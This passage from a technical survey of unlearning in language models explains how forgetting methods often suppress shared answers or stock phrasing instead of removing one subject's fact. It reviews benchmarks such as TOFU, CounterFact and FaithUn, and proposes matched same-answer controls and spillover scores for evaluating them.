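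NPO doesn't avoid the problem, because its fading factor slows all three terms equally and leaves the link's share of the change the same.

### Why similar prompts change together

Real models don't have separate numbers for the three terms, so a shared change has to come from weights that several prompts use. The clearest case is the output layer. It computes the logit of answer $k$ as $w_k\cdot h(x)$, where $h(x)$ is the model's internal state after reading prompt $x$ and $w_k$ is a list of weights for that answer. One step of gradient ascent of size $\eta$ on Ana's prompt $x$ changes the weights by

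$$\Delta w_k=\eta\,(p_k(x)-\mathbf{1}[k=y])\,h(x)$$

The same weights also produce the answer for Bruno's prompt $x'$, so his logits change by

$$\Delta z_k(x')=\eta\,(p_k(x)-\mathbf{1}[k=y])\;h(x)\cdot h(x')$$

Bruno's logit for "football" falls in proportion to the similarity between the model's internal states on his prompt and on Ana's. If the two states have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, a drop of 3.0 in Ana's logit comes with a drop of 2.4 in Bruno's. The probability of "football" for Bruno then falls from 0.968 to about 0.73, if his other logits stay the same. The two states are likely to overlap a good deal because the prompts differ only in the name. Bruno's logit would stay unchanged only if the states were at right angles.

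Dolgova and colleagues used the same update in their proof about unlearned and retrained models. After one step, the two models' predictions diverge by an amount that depends on how much their products $h(x)\cdot h(x')$ differ.

The effect on the loss also depends on Bruno's recorded answer. Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of one set of facts on another from the inner product of their gradients. For the output layer, that product splits into two factors:

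$$\langle g_x,g_{x'}\rangle=\big[(p(x)-e_y)\cdot(p(x')-e_{y'})\big]\;\big[h(x)\cdot h(x')\big]$$

Here $e_y$ is a list with a one for the recorded answer and zeros elsewhere. The left factor compares the errors on the two questions, and the right factor compares the internal states. The left factor is positive for Ana and Bruno (0.0017) and negative for Ana and a tennis player (−0.0052). As long as the states overlap, a step that makes Ana's answer worse also makes Bruno's worse and the tennis player's better, which matches the table.

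*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) reports that the same inner product determines how much retained performance the model must lose for a given amount of forgetting. When the forget and retain gradients point the same way, a step that restores performance on the retain set also restores some of what the model was meant to forget. Footballers in the retain set create this conflict for Ana's fact. Leaving them out makes training look easier, but their answers still depend on the same weights.

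### Suppressing the stock phrase and leaving the name

In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured the overlap between prompts directly. They took a Llama-2-7B model that had learned about TOFU's invented authors and made it unlearn ten of them, using gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. SCRUB keeps the model close to its original outputs on the retain set and pushes it away from them on the forget set. The target questions asked for the ten authors' full names. The researchers compared these with questions about other authors' names and questions about other details of the same ten authors, such as their birthplaces.

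With all three methods, the name questions about other authors were much closer to the targets, both in the model's internal state at the last word and in their gradients. Two questions about the same relation had more in common than two questions about the same person. These measurements are averages over whole sets of questions, taken after unlearning, so they don't show how much any single pair of facts overlaps.

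The overlap affected what the models forgot. TOFU's answers to name questions tend to open with a stock phrase, such as "The full name of the fictitious author born in", followed by the place and date of birth. In the answer about the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, nineteen words come before the three-word name. An ordinary forgetting loss covers the whole sentence, so training can reduce it mostly by making the opening less likely. Yoon and colleagues calculated the loss separately on the stock words and the names, and found that unlearning suppressed the stock words more.

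They then gave the model the question and the start of the answer, up to the name. The model filled in the right name about 90% of the time at every stage of unlearning, even when it had largely stopped producing the stock phrase on its own. With ten authors, 90% is probably nine names. A developer who asked only the original question would have wrongly concluded that the unlearning had worked.

The suppressed phrase was also easy to bring back. In one comparison, Yoon and colleagues trained an unlearned model on name questions about other authors, and after 23 steps it gave 80% of the forgotten names again. Training on other questions about the same ten authors recovered none, even after 47 steps. Models trained to refuse stopped giving the names sooner but regained nearly all of them within a few steps.

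The TOFU experiment can't separate the effect of the relation from that of the wording, because all the name questions share both. Yoon and colleagues came closer with Zephyr-7B, which they trained to forget biomedical articles. They replaced the key terms in sentences from one article with unrelated words, such as "caravans" for enzymes and "stalactites" for a protein family. About 24 steps of training on the altered sentences almost fully restored the model's answers about the original article. The wording alone seems to matter, although the altered text kept a few real fragments, including the name of one enzyme.

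Their remedy is to vary the questions before unlearning. They used GPT-4o to paraphrase each name question and discarded paraphrases with similar structures. After gradient ascent on the varied set, supplying the stock phrase produced 30% of the names at step 25 and none later. The model's ROUGE score on the retain set was 0.41, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original questions, though even 0.41 reflects heavy damage.

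Each author's name is unique, so this experiment is evidence of a shortcut through the relation and its wording, not through a shared answer. Paraphrasing may not help when the answer is shared, because training a model to forget sixty differently worded questions about footballers would still lower the probability of the same word.

### Answering yes whenever the name appears

The shared cue can also be the subject's name. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (Sun, Manakul and colleagues, 2025) tested WHP+, a method that obscures a person's facts with invented ones. It generates passages about other people, replaces their names with the target's and trains the model on the result. Sun and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for ten people with Wikipedia pages, two at a time.

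By the usual measures, the method worked. On open-ended questions about the targets, overlap with the true answers fell from 53 to 21 out of 100. For people the model was meant to remember, the overlap barely changed, from 91 to 90.

Sun and colleagues then asked yes-no questions, such as whether the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach was born in Rantzau, along with versions that named the wrong place. After unlearning, the model answered yes to every question, including all 522 whose correct answer was no. It had learned to answer yes whenever a target's name appeared. It didn't always answer yes to questions without those names, so the yes-no format alone didn't cause the response. The perfect score on true statements is therefore no evidence that the model retains the facts, and an evaluator who tested only true statements could easily conclude by mistake that unlearning had failed.

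Across runs with different learning rates and numbers of invented passages, the rate of yes answers correlated at 0.84 with forgetting on the open-ended questions. Larger updates could cause both, so the correlation doesn't show that the habit of answering yes produces the forgetting. But a developer who picks the run with the lowest open-ended score will probably pick one where that habit is strong.

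This shortcut differs from suppressing "football". The name "Wattenbach" links true and false statements about one man, so most of the damage should stay with him, but some of it spread to the answers. When asked where Rantzau is, the model placed it in the state of New York instead of northern Germany.

Sun and colleagues proposed an alternative, DF-MCQ, which trains on multiple-choice questions. It minimizes

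$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(c\mid x_i)\,\|\,U\big)+\sum_j \mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(c\mid x_j)\,\|\,P_0(c\mid x_j)\big)$$

KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For each question $x_i$ about the target, the loss pushes the model to give all the options $c$ equal probability, written $U$. For each question $x_j$ about someone else, it keeps the probabilities close to those of the original model, $P_0$. Sun and colleagues added this second part because the model could otherwise learn to give the options equal probability on every question. This part also has an advantage over the ordinary retain loss, because it would penalize any change, even an improvement such as the tennis player's rise from 0.90 to 0.98.

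After DF-MCQ, the model refused 93% of open-ended questions about the targets. Its accuracy on five-option multiple-choice questions about them fell from 74% to 19%, close to chance, while WHP+ lowered it only to 37%. DF-MCQ also reduced accuracy more on multiple-choice questions about other things in the targets' Wikipedia pages, from 77% to 63%, compared with 73% for WHP+. Sun and colleagues describe this as a slight shortcut effect of training only on multiple-choice questions, but a loss of over 13 points is more than slight.

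Equal probabilities are also the wrong target when one answer is common. A model that had never heard of Ana would give football a probability of 0.60, and DF-MCQ would push it below that guessing level, to a third. Sun and colleagues didn't test the models on other people who share an answer with the targets, so their results don't show whether either method makes that answer less likely for those people.

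### Frequent facts and frequent answers

A high score after unlearning can come from a frequent fact or a frequent answer, and only the first suggests that the fact survived. If the training text mentions Ana's football career thousands of times, some of her own term has probably survived, but if it mentions her only once, the same score may be a guess based on how common the answer is.

In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) studied frequent facts. They trained four small GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on 10,000 invented biographies and on questions about half of the people. For a sixth of the people, the models saw ten times as many versions of the biography. They then trained the models to unlearn question-answer pairs about either this group or an equally large group with the normal number of versions.

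Unlearning employers from the smallest model lowered question-answering scores below 20%, both for people the model had seen more often and for those it had seen less often. When Krishnan and colleagues gave the model the start of a biography to continue, its completion rate was about 20 percentage points higher for the people it had seen more often. The gap between answering questions and completing biographies was wider in the larger models. After refusal training, biography completion stayed at or above 98% for both groups, so the refusals had left the facts in place.

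The additive formula suggests one reason why frequent facts are harder to remove. Doubling Ana's own term from 3.0 to 6.0 raises her probability of "football" from 0.968 to 0.998. The first step of gradient ascent is then about 20 times smaller, although the term to be removed is twice as large.

The biographies are a fairly clean test because Krishnan and colleagues drew every person's employer at random from the same list of large companies, so the people seen more often had no more predictable employers than the rest. Their experiments with a real model are harder to interpret. The researchers unlearned national capitals, book authors and assorted Wikipedia facts from OLMo-7B, whose training text is public, and sorted the facts by how often subject and answer appeared within 200 words or word pieces of each other. China and Beijing appeared that close together 28 million times, and Aruba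 and Oranjestad 44,000 times.

Rarer facts again faded faster. In some runs, the model stopped giving the frequent answers but still scored above 99% when judging the same answers true or false. However, Beijing is also a far more common word than Oranjestad, and the most frequent Wikipedia facts include several with "Africa" as the answer. The groups therefore differ in answer frequency as well as fact frequency, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

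In the runs that removed employers from the smallest model, scores on the retain set never fell below 0.99, but question-answering scores for people in neither the forget set nor the retain set dropped by 25%. Training on the retain set had preserved the facts in it but not similar facts outside it. In the OLMo experiments, Krishnan and colleagues prevented leakage by excluding every answer in the forget set from the questions they used to measure side effects. This also excluded the questions that would have shown whether unlearning had suppressed an answer for everyone.

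### Shared answers in a synthetic benchmark

A benchmark with many subjects for each answer could measure that damage directly. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026), in *Behemoth*, built one from artificial facts. They trained a 31-million-parameter model on 120,000 subjects with six relations each. They drew the answer to each relation at random from 400 possibilities, so about 300 subjects share each answer to a given relation.

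These experiments mostly replaced answers instead of removing them. One experiment took ten facts with the same answer and changed them all to the same new answer. Another gave ten facts with different answers ten different new ones. With LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that limits the rank of a weight update (how many independent directions it can have), rank 32 was enough for the ten identical changes, while the ten different changes needed at least rank 64. This fits the idea that facts with the same answer can be changed together by a simpler update. Without a limit on rank, though, fine-tuning used complicated updates for both tasks, so training doesn't always produce the simplest update.

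Iofinova and Alistarh also made the model forget a whole relation by training it to give one fixed answer for every subject. They trained on only 5% of the facts in that relation, but the new answer spread to nearly all the others. The training data included no counterexamples, since all the facts to be kept belonged to other relations. The model's accuracy on the remaining facts fell from 95% to between 70% and 80%. They had expected less damage, because training could have changed only the model's output for that relation and left its stored facts intact.

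A variant of the experiment shows that the information can survive such a change. Iofinova and Alistarh built a dataset in which the answer to one relation always determined the answer to another. After full fine-tuning had erased the first relation, the model still answered almost all questions about the second correctly, so anyone who knew the connection could work out the erased answers.

For edits to individual facts, the training data guards against the shared-answer shortcut by including, for every two copies of a changed fact, one fact with the same answer that should stay unchanged and four facts chosen at random. However, the results give only the overall accuracy on the remaining facts and don't separately score those that share the edited answer. With 720,000 facts in total, an edit could destroy all 300 facts with one answer and lower overall accuracy by just 0.04 percentage points,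 so high overall accuracy doesn't show that these facts survived. A separate test on the roughly 300 subjects with the edited answer could show whether they did.

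## Building same-answer controls

A same-answer control is a fact with the same answer as a removed fact but a different subject, and the model should retain it after unlearning. If a developer removes "Ana plays football", then "Bruno plays football" is a same-answer control. A benchmark average can hide the loss of all these controls, so the developer has to test them separately.

Only a factual question with the same answer, such as which sport Bruno plays, can show whether removing Ana's sport also harmed what the model knows about other football players. Ana's own answer can't distinguish removal of her fact from suppression of "football" for everyone, and questions about her birthplace or about tennis players can stay right in both cases. A question about an invented person would reveal the suppression, but it can't measure the harm to Bruno because the model has no fact about an invented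 person to lose.

Many evaluations leave these questions out, as Krishnan and colleagues did in their OLMo experiments. *GONE* (2026), a benchmark based on a network of linked facts, tests whether a model keeps facts within a few steps of the forgotten subject. Those facts might not include anyone who shares her answer. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) samples 30 facts within three steps of either the subject or the answer and combines the results in one score. If five of the 30 were about other footballers and the model lost all five, the score would fall by only 17%.

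### Neighbouring facts in knowledge editing

The idea of testing facts with the same answer comes from knowledge editing, which replaces one answer in a trained model with another. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of a single layer, and CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 records. Each record specifies a false edit, such as moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to another city. The records have only 749 different answers, so most answers belong to many subjects.

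To check for side effects, Meng and colleagues searched the public database Wikidata for other subjects with the same relation and original answer. For the Eiffel Tower, these might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées. For each record, they sampled ten questions about such subjects, which they called neighbourhood prompts. They expected an edit to spill over most easily to these subjects because the model represents them similarly to the edited one.

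An older test set, zsRE, checks each edit with one unrelated fact drawn at random. GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits with seven different methods, so every method looked harmless. On CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, the model passed 78.1% of the time before editing, 75.4% after ROME and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. The two tests score answers differently, so the drops aren't directly comparable, but the neighbourhood prompts detected damage that the random facts missed.

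CounterFact's pass criterion doesn't suit unlearning because it requires the original answer to be more probable than the new one, and unlearning has no new answer. A drop in the score also doesn't show whether the original answer became less likely or the new one more likely. Meng and colleagues mostly describe the second problem, in which edited models give the new answer for unrelated subjects. Their work is therefore a good guide to choosing controls, but weak evidence that forgetting suppresses answers.

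Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, made the test stricter by putting the edit statement before each neighbourhood prompt. After an edit that changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the prompt states the new "fact" and then asks for Montesquieu's native language. They called the new version CounterFact+. These are the pass rates for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters:

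| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 79% | 54% |
| MEMIT (ROME spread over several layers) | 82% | 40% |
| ROME | 79% | 33% |

The unedited model also did worse, perhaps because models tend to repeat words they have just read. The full drop of 46 points therefore can't be attributed to ROME. A fairer measure is the gap between the edited and unedited models, which grew from 4 points to 30.

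A similar test for unlearning would mention the forgotten subject before asking about the control. *RA²* (2026), which proposes a way to protect useful knowledge close to the forget set, gives an example from a model trained with RMU to forget hazardous biology. When asked which blood cells carry oxygen after text about biosecurity, the model produced a nonsensical sentence about accidents. This is only one example, but a developer who asked the question without the preceding text might have missed the problem.

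The sentence added about Ana should name her without naming her sport, as in "Ana arrived early. Bruno plays". If the prompt included "Ana plays football", the model could copy "football" from it, which would hide any suppression. The developer should give the original model the same prompts.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models over every possible next word. This catches changes that a comparison of two answers misses, such as a rise in the probability of "Vatican" after an edit that moved the Louvre to Rome. But KL divergence counts improvements as well as losses, so it can supplement but not replace a measure of how much an answer's score drops.

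### A control for each kind of damage

Bruno's answer can get worse because the model has suppressed "football", lost some of its ability to say what sport anyone plays, or become worse at everything. In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) ran gradient ascent on 15% of their facts, and Llama-3.1-8B's score fell to zero on the forget set, on facts with the same answers and on everything else they had set aside to keep. The model had collapsed, but the same-answer score alone would have looked like extreme answer suppression.

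A different-answer control tests for general damage. It is a fact that matches the same-answer control in relation, popularity and starting score, but whose answer isn't in the forget set. If the model's answer for Bruno gets worse and its answer for a comparable tennis player doesn't, general damage can't explain the decline.

Crossing the answer with the relation gives four kinds of control. Other questions about Ana make a fifth. The table shows what should happen to the probability of the correct answer under each kind of damage:

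| Control | Example | "Football" suppressed after "plays" | "Football" suppressed everywhere | All sports suppressed after "plays" | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer, same relation | Bruno plays football | Falls | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Same answer, different relation | Brazil's most watched sport is football | Steady | Falls | Steady | Falls |
| Different answer, same relation | Carla plays tennis | Steady or rises | Steady or rises | Falls | Falls |
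| Different answer, different relation | India's most watched sport is cricket | Steady | Steady or rises | Steady | Falls |
| Same subject | Ana was born in Porto | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls |

If training removed only Ana's link to football, all five should stay steady. Real results will be less clear, because one training run can cause several kinds of damage at once.

Controls with the same relation are the most sensitive, because their prompts are closest to Ana's. Controls with a different relation show how far the suppression reaches. A developer who includes only one kind can easily misread the result. For example, *FaithUn* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes same-answer questions in which the relation may differ, and a model could still answer those with a different relation correctly after "football" had become unlikely for every athlete.

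The same-subject questions detect a different fault, in which the model loses or suppresses everything about Ana. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) added such questions to CounterFact. Its editing method scored over 30% higher on them than the leading alternatives, although the methods scored similarly on the older tests. Good results for Bruno therefore don't guarantee that the model can still give Ana's birthplace.

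If the forget set covers every common sport, no controls remain that have the same relation but a different answer. The developer can then leave one sport out of the forget set while testing the method, or use controls with other relations and accept a weaker comparison.

### Unique and secret answers

Some answers have no same-answer controls. If Ana wants her phone number removed, for example, nobody else should have that number, so suppressing it everywhere would not harm anyone else's facts. This makes the objection to shortcuts much weaker. Unlearning could still make the model worse at giving any phone number, which is a shortcut through the relation, or make her area code less likely, which is a shortcut through part of the answer. Other people's public numbers, including some with the same area code, can be used to test for both.

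It may still matter whether the model lost the link or only suppressed the number, since later training could undo the suppression. One possible check is to say in the prompt that the number belongs to an invented shop, then ask for the shop's number. A model that can't repeat it has probably suppressed the digits themselves. A correct answer is weaker evidence against suppression, because copying a number from a prompt is much easier than recalling it. In a laboratory, researchers could avoid this problem by teaching the model the same made-up number for several invented people before unlearning one of them. Doing this with Ana's real number would spread the data she wants removed.

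In other cases the answer itself is the secret, such as the code name of an unreleased product. *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) gives an example where the user marks "Paris" as a word to forget. When asked which three cities are known for the Colosseum, the Eiffel Tower and the Statue of Liberty, the model lists only Rome and New York. If the goal is to remove an answer everywhere, a drop in performance on other facts with that answer is a success, and those facts belong in the forget set.

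The developer should decide which kind of removal the request calls for before seeing any results. Otherwise, the developer could easily explain away a poor score on Bruno by deciding afterwards that "football" was sensitive. Ana's request is about her connection to football, and the word itself isn't sensitive.

### Which facts to exclude

A same-answer fact can be evidence for the forgotten one. If the model knows that Bruno plays football and that Ana is his teammate, it can infer that Ana plays football even after that fact is removed. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* warns that forgotten facts can persist through correlated information like this. A thorough unlearning method might deliberately remove Bruno's sport as well to prevent the inference.

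*Making LLMs Truly Forget* treats such chains as part of the target. It looks for chains of facts that together support the forgotten one, and counts a chain as broken once the model gets at least one of its facts wrong or has no confidence in that fact. If Bruno's fact is in such a chain, a drop in his score could be a side effect or the intended result.

Bruno therefore shouldn't be Ana's teammate, coach or relative. A developer can search a database such as Wikidata for short connections between Ana and each candidate, and exclude any candidate who has one. The connection through football doesn't count, because every control has it. The database won't contain every connection the model has learned, so it also helps to give the model the control fact and ask what Ana plays. If "football" becomes much more likely than it does after a similar fact about an unrelated footballer, the control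 is unsuitable.

Excluding people connected to Ana may also exclude the subjects most exposed to spillover. The best controls are people who resemble Ana but provide no evidence about her, such as footballers from the same country and period who played for other clubs.

### Matching the controls

Comparison groups need matched starting scores. In Borisiuk and colleagues' study, Gemma 7B scored 0.73 before unlearning on facts that shared an answer with the rare forget set, but 0.50 on the retain set as a whole. A later difference between those groups could reflect their different starting scores as well as the effect of unlearning.

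The earlier formula for an answer's logit shows how large this problem can be. Suppose the logit for "football" falls by 3.0 for everyone. If the answer's probability starts at 0.968 for one footballer and 0.998 for another, it falls to 0.60 for the first and 0.968 for the second. The first drop is about 12 times as large, even though the suppression is identical. The developer should therefore match controls on the starting probability, or better on its log-odds, and not only on whether the original answer was correct.

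If the developer samples answers to decide which facts the model knows, some facts will pass by luck. These facts will tend to score lower the next time, even if nobody changes the model. A second sample, not used to choose the controls, gives a fairer starting score.

The developer needs to match popularity separately, because frequent facts are harder to remove. The same unlearning might make the model lose the answer for an obscure footballer but keep it for a famous one. The same-answer controls should match both Ana and the different-answer controls, since the developer will compare them with each.

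Answer length matters because a model produces an answer one token at a time. If unlearning halves the probability of every token, a one-token answer keeps half its original probability and a four-token answer keeps a sixteenth. "Table tennis" would therefore be a poor match for "football" unless both had the same number of tokens.

The questions should also use the same wording for every person. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning mostly suppressed stock phrases, so a control with unusual phrasing could miss damage that users would see when they ask ordinary questions. Repeating every question in wording that wasn't in the training data helps separate suppression of the phrasing from suppression of the answer.

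The hardest thing to match is how similarly the model represents the people. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) calls two subjects superposed when the model's representations of them align beyond a threshold in at least one layer. Changing one representation then shifts the other. If the footballers come from Ana's country and the tennis players don't, the model may forget more about the footballers because of their nationality, not because of football.

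Drawing both groups from the same country, sex and period should remove much of this bias. Matching them perfectly on the model's internal similarity could also remove part of the effect the developer wants to measure, because some of that similarity comes from football, the cue under test.

### Keeping the controls out of training

Once people know the controls, they can train on them. A developer could put Bruno in the retain set, which would preserve the model's answer about him but leave its answers about every other footballer damaged. A developer can also fit the method to the controls unintentionally, by trying ten settings and keeping the one with the best control score, even if no control was a training example.

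As Krishnan and colleagues found with their retain set, results on trained facts are a poor guide to results on untrained ones. Fixed benchmarks let developers tune to known questions, and *Position* (2024), a survey of that year's work on unlearning in language models, found that researchers mostly judged success on such benchmarks. *FAME* (2025), a benchmark of fictional actors, repeats the criticism that these benchmarks are vulnerable to changes that make the information to be forgotten and the information to be retained depend on each other.

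One defence is to split the eligible footballers at random into three groups. The first can go into the retain set, the second is for choosing settings, and the third stays unused until the final test. All facts about one person should go into the same group, and someone other than the developer can keep the list for the final test.

Training on some footballers to preserve footballers in general is legitimate if it also protects those left out of training. A large gap between trained and untrained footballers would show that the method had preserved only its examples. Success on football doesn't prove that the method protects other answers, so a general claim about the method also needs controls for answers that weren't used to develop it.

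### Two control scores

Let $D_F$ be the average drop in score on the forget set, $D_S$ the drop on the same-answer controls and $D_D$ the drop on the different-answer controls. Each drop is the score before unlearning minus the score afterwards. Two differences summarise the results:

$$\text{control-adjusted forgetting}=D_F-D_S$$

$$\text{answer-specific spillover}=D_S-D_D$$

Control-adjusted forgetting measures how much larger the drop is for Ana than for comparable people with the same answer. Answer-specific spillover measures how much larger the drop is for those people than for comparable people with other answers. Adding both scores to $D_D$ gives the total drop on the forget set, so a developer can see how much each part contributes.

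The next table applies the scores to the earlier example of three sports. Ana, Bruno and Carla (the tennis player) each start with a subject-specific term of 3.0. The drops are in log-odds, and a negative drop is an improvement.

| What unlearning did | Ana | Bruno | Carla | Control-adjusted forgetting | Answer-specific spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed Ana's link | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
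| Lowered "football" by 3.0 for everyone | 3.0 | 3.0 | −1.7 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Lowered "football" by 3.0 for Ana and 2.4 for others | 3.0 | 2.4 | −1.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| Removed every athlete's link | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |

Ana's own drop is the same in every row, so only the controls distinguish the cases. In the second row, the spillover is 4.7 even though Bruno lost only 3.0, because Carla gained from the fall in "football". The developer should therefore report the three drops along with the two scores, so that readers don't mistake 4.7 for the amount Bruno lost to suppression.

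Log-odds matter most in the last row, where the model loses every athlete's link and guesses football. If the developer scores only the most likely answer, the model is still right about Bruno but now wrong about Carla. The spillover would then be −100 percentage points, as if unlearning had selectively preserved the footballers' links. Plain probabilities give −0.23. Log-odds give the correct result of zero, because the model lost the same amount of memory about every athlete.

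Control-adjusted forgetting is zero both in the second row, where Ana's link is intact, and in the last row, where the model has lost it along with everyone else's. The developer therefore needs the memory score to tell whether her link survived.

A high score doesn't prove removal either. A model would have high control-adjusted forgetting and no answer-specific spillover if it refused to discuss Ana but no one else, or if it had pushed "football" far below the guessing level for her. The score measures how specific the drop was to Ana, not whether the drop stopped at the right level or could be reversed.

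### How many controls are needed

A few footballers are enough to reveal a complete collapse, but smaller spillovers need more. Suppose the developer marks answers right or wrong and expects accuracies of $p_S$ and $p_D$ on the two control groups after unlearning. If both groups started equally accurate, the number needed in each is roughly

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,[\,p_S(1-p_S)+p_D(1-p_D)\,]}{(p_D-p_S)^2}$$

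The factor of 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the different-answer controls stay at 95%, each group needs about 430 facts to detect a fall to 90% in the same-answer controls, about 137 to detect a fall to 85%, and 46 to detect a fall to 75%. A test with ten controls per group could easily miss spillover that affects one footballer in ten.

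Log-odds can reveal smaller changes because they fall before the answer becomes wrong. If the drops within each group have a standard deviation of 1.0, about 63 facts per group are enough to detect a difference of 0.5 in log-odds, such as a fall in probability from 0.968 to 0.948. Most right-or-wrong tests wouldn't detect a change that small. The standard deviation is an assumption, and a trial with 20 or 30 controls would give the developer a better estimate.

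These calculations treat each control as independent, which is reasonable for a conclusion about football alone. For a conclusion about answers in general, 137 footballers are closer to one example than to 137, because a change to "football" affects them all. With ten controls per answer and a correlation of 0.2 between their drops, the developer needs $1+9\times0.2=2.8$ times as many facts. This raises each group from 137 facts to about 384, and the same-answer controls have to cover about 39 different answers.

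Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues calculated the uncertainty in their scores by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a new sample from the results and recalculating the average. A developer can do the same with the control scores, but should redraw each answer together with all its controls, because redrawing individual footballers would make the result look more certain than it is.

More controls can't make up for a forget set with a single fact. If Ana's fact is the only one, the developer can compare her drop with the individual drops of 99 same-answer controls. If unlearning affected her no differently from the other footballers, hers would be the largest of the 100 only 1% of the time. But her question was in the training data, so even a shortcut would probably affect her slightly more than the others. In the table's third row she would rank first every time, although Bruno's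 drop was 80% as large as hers. The developer should therefore report the size of the difference, 0.6 out of 3.0, as well as her rank.

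## What tests with same-answer questions have found

Two benchmarks, FaithUn and UNLamb, report separate scores for same-answer questions after unlearning. Yang and colleagues built FaithUn from facts about celebrities that the models had learned in their main training. Borisiuk and colleagues built UNLamb from 11,600 facts about popular and obscure subjects, and fine-tuned their models on all of them before unlearning. In both benchmarks, most methods made the models worse at same-answer questions. Scores on these questions usually fell more than scores on other questions the models should still have answered in FaithUn, but mostly not in UNLamb.

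### What FaithUn counts as a failure

Yang and colleagues call an unlearning method superficial if it makes either of two mistakes. Take a question $j$ that isn't in the forget set and that the model answered correctly before unlearning. Let $\kappa_F$ be the set of facts to forget, $\kappa_j$ the facts needed to answer question $j$, and $M_j$ equal to 1 if the model still answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The method is superficial if

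$$(\kappa_F\cap\kappa_j\neq\varnothing\;\wedge\;M_j=1)\;\vee\;(\kappa_F\cap\kappa_j=\varnothing\;\wedge\;M_j=0)$$

Unlearning goes wrong if the model still answers a question that depends on the forgotten fact, or fails one that doesn't. For example, a model that has forgotten Tom Cruise's citizenship should no longer be able to name the continent his country is in, but it should still be able to say that Andy Warhol was an American citizen. Yang and colleagues use questions like the one about Warhol to test for shortcut unlearning.

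The definition counts a correct guess as a failure to forget, though a model that had never heard of Tom Cruise might well guess North America. The definition is also too strict to use as a pass mark, since one lost fact is enough to make a method superficial, so the benchmark reports percentages.

Yang and colleagues took 200 people from a popularity ranking by the polling company YouGov and collected facts about them from Wikidata, covering 19 relations such as citizenship, birthplace and sport. They used GPT-4o mini to turn these facts into 664 basic questions with three rewordings each, 1,714 two-step questions like the one about Tom Cruise's continent, and 4,671 same-answer questions. For example, the basic question about LeBron James's sport comes with same-answer questions about Kevin Durant, Wilt Chamberlain and Larry Bird.

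The same-answer questions cover relations in similar proportions to the basic questions, so they are sensitive to changes in a shared relation as well as a shared answer. But some are poor controls. One asks for Prince Andrew's mother after the model has unlearned the mother of Charles III, and another asks for the father of Hillary Clinton's brother after the model has unlearned Hillary Clinton's father. A model that retains the sibling relationships can infer the forgotten answer from the answer to the control question, so losing both facts isn't clearly a mistake.

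### How the models scored

Yang and colleagues tested Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and Llama-3.2 with 3 billion. They used 5% of the basic questions, or 33 facts, as the forget set and another 10% as the retain set. They kept 70% out of training as a general test.

The models were trained to unlearn the facts using open questions, but the tests used three-option questions, with the two wrong options drawn from other answers to the same relation. Training stopped once accuracy on the forget set fell to 33%, the level expected from random guessing.

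That stopping point is probably too low for common answers. In one two-step question about citizenship, the options are the United States, Spain and Vatican City, and a model with no information about the person would probably choose the United States. The wrong options in the basic questions are drawn the same way, so a model that had never learned the facts might score well above 33%. Continuing to unlearn until the score falls to 33% could then require pushing common answers below the guessing level, which encourages the suppression that the same-answer questions are meant to detect.

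The methods included two versions of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one reply over another. One version trains the model to prefer a random wrong answer to the true one, and the other trains it to prefer "I can't answer the question." The table shows how many percentage points lower the model scored on the general test and the same-answer questions after each method, calculated from the published scores. KLUE is the method Yang and colleagues propose.

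| Method | Gemma-2 2B: general / same-answer | Llama-3.2 3B: general / same-answer | Gemma-2 9B: general / same-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 37.1 / 42.4 | 32.8 / 46.5 | 49.4 / 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 8.4 / 13.1 | 19.0 / 27.9 | 6.0 / 18.1 |
| DPO, refusal | 17.0 / 16.1 | 17.6 / 29.8 | 14.6 / 26.9 |
| DPO, wrong answer | 21.0 / 27.9 | 22.4 / 42.4 | 26.7 / 43.5 |
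| NPO | 25.2 / 26.9 | not reported | not reported |
| RMU | 7.0 / 11.9 | not reported | not reported |
| KLUE | 3.0 / 4.9 | 9.7 / 20.5 | 0.0 / 5.1 |

Scores fell further on the same-answer questions than on the general test in 16 of the 17 comparisons. The extra loss averaged 3.5 points for the smaller Gemma, 13.1 for Llama and 10.6 for the larger Gemma. After gradient ascent with a retain loss, the larger Gemma lost 6 points on the general test and three times as many on facts that share an answer with the forget set. A developer who looked only at the general test would have missed this larger loss.

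The extra loss may not all be answer-specific spillover, because the general test doesn't provide matched controls with different answers. Its questions are about the same 200 celebrities as the forget set, whereas the same-answer subjects all come from outside that list. Most of them are presumably less famous, and a weaker memory can fail more easily under the same damage. The models also started 2 to 6 points lower on the same-answer questions. Both differences could make the spillover look larger than it is.

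Another flaw could make the gap between the two columns understate the effect. Citizenship is the most common relation in the basic questions, and many of the celebrities are American, so the general test must contain many facts whose answers are also in the forget set. If training suppressed "United States", the general score would fall too, which would narrow the gap.

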